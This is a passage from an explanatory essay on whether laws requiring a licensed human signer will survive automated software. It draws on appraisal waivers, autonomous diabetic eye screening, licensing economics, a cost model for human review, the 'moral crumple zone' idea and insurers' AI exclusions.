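To get an appraisal waiver, the lender enters the purchase price, or its own estimate of the home's value if the owner is refinancing, into Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's underwriting software. The software compares that figure with a database of past appraisals and sales, and assesses the other risks of the loan. If it offers a waiver and the lender accepts, nobody appraises the house. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac also gives up its usual right to make the lender buy back the loan if the valuation was wrong, so it bears the loss from its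 own software's mistakes.

A home-purchase loan with an appraisal waiver could cover at most 80% of the price until early 2025, when the limit rose to 90%. The limit is 97% if a trained data collector, who doesn't need an appraiser's licence, visits and photographs the house.

These limits exist because the same overvaluation does more harm on a larger loan. Suppose the software accepts $400,000 for a house worth $360,000. A $240,000 loan is 67% of the true value, so selling the house would probably repay it. A $380,000 loan is $20,000 more than the house is worth, even before the cost of a foreclosure.

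In early 2021, at the height of a refinancing boom, nearly half of the loans the two companies bought had waivers. The share fell to well below a fifth once interest rates rose and fewer people refinanced.

The waivers have not led to obvious losses. At the end of 2024, well under 1% of Fannie Mae's home loans were seriously overdue. But this is weak evidence that appraisals were unnecessary. Waivers were offered on loans that already looked safe, and house prices rose by about 40% between early 2020 and mid-2022, which would have hidden most overvaluations. A better test would compare loans made with a waiver to loans where the lender was offered a waiver but ordered an appraisal anyway.

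Appraisals were also a weaker check than they appeared. Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia reported in 2015 that fewer than 10% of appraisals for home purchases were below the agreed price, and about 30% matched it exactly. Appraisers usually know the price before they start, and a low appraisal can stop a sale that everyone involved wants.

The occasional low appraisal helps the buyer, who can use it to negotiate a lower price. Fannie Mae has little reason to count this benefit when it decides whether an appraisal is worth having, because it loses nothing when a buyer overpays but keeps up the payments.

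### Eye scans without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment prevents most of this, but many patients miss their yearly eye examination. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that tests for this damage in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. The FDA said the software gives this answer "without the need for a clinician to also interpret the image or results".

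The company tested the software at ten primary care sites, and 819 patients had usable results. Specialists at a separate reading centre used more detailed images to determine which patients had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of the 198 who did, or 87%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't, or 90%. About 4% of the patients it cleared had the disease, and they could still be diagnosed at the next yearly test. Of those it referred, 27% did not need to see a specialist.

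The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed. The AMA had similarly said in its 2019 policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance. A doctor who ignores a referral from the software is still responsible for that decision.

Removing the signer was feasible in both cases partly because the software had a narrow job, which was to give a yes or no about one price or one disease. Its developers could also compare thousands of its answers with known results, and a company that could afford to pay for the software's mistakes agreed to do so.

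An engineer's repair drawings meet none of these conditions well. There aren't thousands of piers like the one in the Bronx, with known outcomes, to test a program on. A bad design may stand for decades before it fails, and by then the software company may no longer exist. Prescription renewals are in between, because they are narrow and plentiful, but if a patient falls ill two months later, it can be hard to tell whether the renewal was the cause.

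### Reasons to expect signatures to last

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could drop the appraisal because they had written the rule themselves. A New York permit office that wanted to accept unsealed plans would need the legislature to change the law. Legislatures have often widened the group of people who may sign, as they did over several decades to let some nurses prescribe, but they rarely abolish a licence. In 2015, the economists Thornton and Timmons found only eight occupations that states had stopped licensing in the previous 40 years. Legislatures have also been slow to let AI companies practise medicine. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions of the Cicero Institute's act in 2026, and neither state passed one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

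Courts are also used to judging people. If an engineer's design fails, another engineer can testify about what a competent one would have done. Programs have no equivalent standard of care, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product whose maker must pay for defects. An injured person can also sue the signer without first finding out how the software works.

Software companies can benefit from a human signer too. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case over a patient's death in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. AI companies may therefore prefer that a doctor approve every answer, whether or not this makes patients safer.

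The professions are also defending their role. AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal for the association's 2026 annual meeting, called for model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing.

Engineers make much the same argument. The research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies interviewed 21 people, including firm leaders, clients, insurers, lawyers, software vendors and licensing officials. According to its report, *Leading Through AI Risk* (ACEC Research Institute, 2026), they consistently rejected the idea that AI would replace engineers' judgment and agreed that engineers remain responsible for their work, however they use AI. Software vendors might have been expected to argue the opposite, but they also sell to engineers. The institute notes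 that interviews with 21 selected people can't show how common these views are. Lucas (2026), in *AI won't sink A&E firms. Poor governance will*, suggests that design firms can turn the seal requirement into a selling point with clients.

### Whom does licensing protect?

Many economists suspect that professions defend licensing mainly because it limits competition. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that even doctors should not need a licence, because the medical profession used licensing to limit the number of doctors and raise their income. Kleiner and Krueger estimated in 2013 that 29% of American workers needed a licence and that licensing was associated with about 18% higher pay. Higher pay could reflect better work, so it matters whether licensing improves quality.

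The usual argument for licensing is that customers can't judge quality for themselves. If patients can't tell good doctors from bad ones, they won't pay more for good ones, who may then leave the market. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can make customers better off in this situation. He also showed that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, because its members gain from the higher prices.

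The evidence on whether stricter licensing improves quality is mixed. In 2016, Kleiner and three colleagues compared states with stricter and looser rules for nurse practitioners. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, with no visible effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. But Anderson and colleagues found that fewer mothers died in childbirth when American states began licensing midwives in the early 20th century. Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners in Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments used more resources than physicians and had worse results.

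These studies compare people with more and less training, so they can't show whether a doctor's approval improves a program's answer. Leland's warning about who sets the standard still applies to AI, because the state boards that would decide how much human involvement AI work needs are made up largely of people who do that work for a living.

North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board can be liable under antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. A board that ordered an AI company out of business without that supervision could face the same challenge. The ruling doesn't protect companies from a ban passed by the legislature itself.

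The professions reply that they offer more than a set of tasks. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026), the AMA wrote that its aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". It argued that patients would still need physicians to weigh competing risks, consider the patient's wishes, and answer for the decision. This reasonably describes a difficult treatment choice, but it is less convincing for renewing a prescription for allergy tablets, where there may be little to weigh.

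### Reasons to expect signatures to go

Signers are expensive, and some places don't have enough of them. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Regulators have already suspended a signature requirement at least once because of a shortage. In 2019 federal regulators temporarily lifted the licensed-appraiser rule for smaller loans in North Dakota, after the state said buyers were waiting too long for appraisals.

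AI may also become better than the people who check it. In an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his coauthors argued that generative AI already matches or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, choosing tests, diagnosing, prescribing, and managing chronic disease. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, they expect autonomous AI to be ready for real use in some areas of medicine by 2030 and think human review may make results worse. Experiments partly support this concern, since reviewers sometimes replace correct answers with wrong ones.

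John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that a diagnostic test is not the whole practice of medicine, which he called "an art." He may be right, but software can still make a specific signature unnecessary. The yearly eye test for diabetes used to require a specialist, and now a diagnostic test by software can take its place.

Once a company accepts liability, as Digital Diagnostics did, an injured patient has someone other than the doctor to sue. The protection this gives depends on the company's insurance and contract terms, which is why Utah forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

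### When a review pays for itself

A calculation with invented figures shows when a firm would choose to keep a human reviewer. Suppose software prepares documents with an error rate of 0.5%, and a professional who reviews each one for $20 cuts that rate to 0.3%. The average error causes $5,000 in damages, which the firm has to pay.

The review prevents a $5,000 error in 0.2% of documents, which saves an average of $10 per document. Each review costs $20, so the firm loses an average of $10 per document and will stop reviewing unless the law or an insurer requires it.

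The answer depends heavily on the damages:

| Average damages per error | Saved per document | Gain or loss after paying $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2 | –$18 |
| $5,000 | $10 | –$10 |
| $10,000 | $20 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $100 | +$80 |
| $1,000,000 | $2,000 | +$1,980 |

The review pays for itself once average damages exceed $10,000 ($20 divided by 0.002). Firms that design buildings would therefore keep their reviewers, unlike firms that process small refunds.

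This assumes that the firm pays for all the harm it causes. If only 5% of the people harmed ever make a claim, the break-even point rises from $10,000 to $200,000. At $50,000 per error, the review would save the firm $5 per document and the public $100, so the firm would drop a review that is well worth having. Required signatures are easiest to justify when firms pay for so little of the harm they cause, which is more common where lawsuits are hard to bring or contracts cap damages.

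If the firm pays damages in full and they average $5,000 per error, a law requiring the review is hard to defend on cost alone. For a million documents, it would make firms spend $20 million to prevent 2,000 errors that would cause $10 million in damages. The law might still be worthwhile if the damages leave out important harms, such as lost public trust or suffering that courts undervalue.

An insurer would save $10 per document from the review, because it would pay the claims while the firm pays the reviewer. But if it required the review and passed on the saving, the firm would pay $20 per document to reduce its premium by $10. A rival insurer could win the firm's business by dropping the requirement.

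More accurate software makes review less worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 0.05% and the reviewer still catches 40% of errors, review prevents an error in one of every 5,000 documents, and the break-even point rises to $100,000. If software also cut the cost of a review to $2, the break-even point would fall back to $10,000.

A firm can also review only some documents. Suppose nine documents in ten would cause $1,000 of damage if wrong and the tenth would cause $41,000, so the average is still $5,000. Reviewing everything loses $10 per document, but reviewing only the risky tenth saves $82 for each $20 spent. Appraisal waivers work roughly this way, since Fannie Mae still wants an appraiser when the loan is large compared with the price. The method depends on the firm knowing in advance which documents are risky. The Bronx drawings might have looked routine to anyone sorting them by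 type, because they were for a brick façade repair.

### Blame without control

Even if the law keeps a human signer, that person may have little power over the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

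One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew, who suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing instruments, stalled the aircraft. The automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then handed over control when the situation was most difficult, but many accounts blamed the pilots.

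A 2018 crash in Arizona shows how the law can have the same effect. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but did not identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez had some control, because she could have watched the road, but Uber had designed the system and given one person the tedious job of waiting for it to fail.

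Signers differ in how much they can do to prevent a mistake. Koenigsberg, the engineer in the Bronx, could have requested the original drawings and asked for shoring. A doctor whose employer allows ten seconds for each AI recommendation has much less chance of preventing a mistake. Utah's pilots have the reverse problem, because the named prescriber is largely protected from discipline for relying on the AI.

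In October 2026 the AMA published a brief on liability that would protect physicians from taking the blame for other parties' failures. It assigns responsibility according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as Nonalgorithmic quotes it. Developers would answer for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA's reasoning, as summarised in Healthcare Dive's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026), is that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and harm to patients when so much of how the AI is built and used is outside their control.

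The principle resembles one from law and economics that Guido Calabresi set out in 1970. He argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to avoid it. A physician can spot an AI's recommendation of ten times the normal dose in seconds, and should be responsible for missing it. But the physician may have no way to tell when a sensible-looking recommendation is based on incomplete lab results, which Bettelheim gives as one of the AMA's own examples.

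The AMA has been making this argument for some time. In 2024 its then president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, objected to a federal rule that he said would make clinicians alone liable if an algorithm discriminated against a patient. He also had reservations about guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, according to Law360, and thought responsibility should lie with whoever was best placed to reduce the harm.

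Engineering law has taken the opposite approach. After the Hyatt Regency collapse, the court held Jack Gillum responsible for a connection he had expected a fabricator to design, because his seal meant he could not delegate that duty. The ruling was hard on Gillum, but it left no doubt about who was responsible. Under the AMA's approach, a patient would first have to work out whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor could have prevented the harm, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. One solution is to let the patient recover full damages from any responsible party and have the responsible parties divide the cost among themselves.

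In November the AMA went beyond its brief and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough insurance and publish data on their products' performance. Hospitals or insurers that force doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harm it causes.

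The AMA's wish to protect physicians from liability fits awkwardly with its August framework, which gives accountability as one reason patients will still need physicians. The two positions are compatible if physicians answer for their own judgment and developers for hidden defects. But the more liability moves to developers, the less an AI company gains from paying a doctor to sign. Protecting physicians may therefore weaken one of the main arguments for keeping them involved.

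### What insurers will cover

Liability is of little use to an injured person if nobody can pay. For years, ordinary insurance policies covered losses involving AI because they didn't mention it, which Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" a system that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

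These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which pay for accidents such as a visitor's fall and often exclude professional mistakes anyway. Engineers and doctors rely mainly on professional liability insurance, where the terms vary more. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including one that covers professional errors. The exclusion applies to the use or development of AI and even to a failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

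Suppose an engineer asks a language model to summarise a soil report, and the summary leaves out a layer of soft clay. The engineer seals the foundation design without reading the report, and the building cracks. The engineer is negligent, just as if a human assistant had written the summary. Under an absolute exclusion, however, the insurer might refuse to pay. The seal would still identify someone to sue, but the owner could recover only what the engineer or the firm could afford, which might not be enough to justify a lawsuit.

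Other insurers cover AI explicitly. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes endorsements that cover listed AI risks but may leave out unlisted ones. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that some endorsements restore cover under specific conditions, and that insurers are also developing separate AI policies. According to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, some British insurers are adding explicit cover while American ones concentrate on exclusions. Medical Economics (2025) reports that The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, said in October 2025 that it had no AI exclusion and would still defend a physician if AI had played a part in a claim.

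It is still unclear how many insurers will use the exclusions. In July 2026 they were filing them with state regulators, but few renewals had yet shown what they would insist on, and no leading court case had interpreted the wording. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and said there had been very few claims (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers sell insurance, so they have an interest in policies that cover more, but Doyle's colleague Nick Studer made a good practical point that where AI is just a new part of an old risk, it may be impossible to separate its contribution to a loss from other causes.

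Insurers have more reason for caution than the number of claims suggests, because one fault in a program can affect every document it prepares. In another invented example, software prepares 100,000 documents a year, and each error costs $5,000. If 0.3% of the documents contain unrelated errors, the insurer pays about $1.5 million in a typical year, and rarely much more. Now suppose the software makes no errors in most years but has a 0.3% chance each year of a fault that ruins every document. The average cost is still $1.5 million a year, but the insurer pays $500 million in a year when the fault occurs.

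A human signer reduces that danger only if they would notice the fault the designs share. If hundreds of engineers check the same program's designs, one of them might well notice it, unless they all trust the program for the same reason.

Some insurers of professionals already make a human decision a condition of cover. Medical Protection, a British-based organisation that defends doctors and pays claims against them, helps with cases involving AI only if "a human remains as the decision maker". Its *New position* (2025) excludes fully autonomous systems, defined as those where a clinician doesn't keep oversight or the final decision. It also excludes claims over defects in the AI, and cases where a doctor used AI to give treatment outside their normal practice.

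A doctor relying on these terms would have a strong reason to refuse to put their name on prescriptions that an AI issues alone. The terms are less clear about a doctor who approves every recommendation without reading it. That doctor formally makes the final decision, but Medical Protection also says that AI must not replace clinical judgment. It doesn't set a minimum review time or ask for proof that a review took place, so the question would probably come up only after a patient had made a claim.
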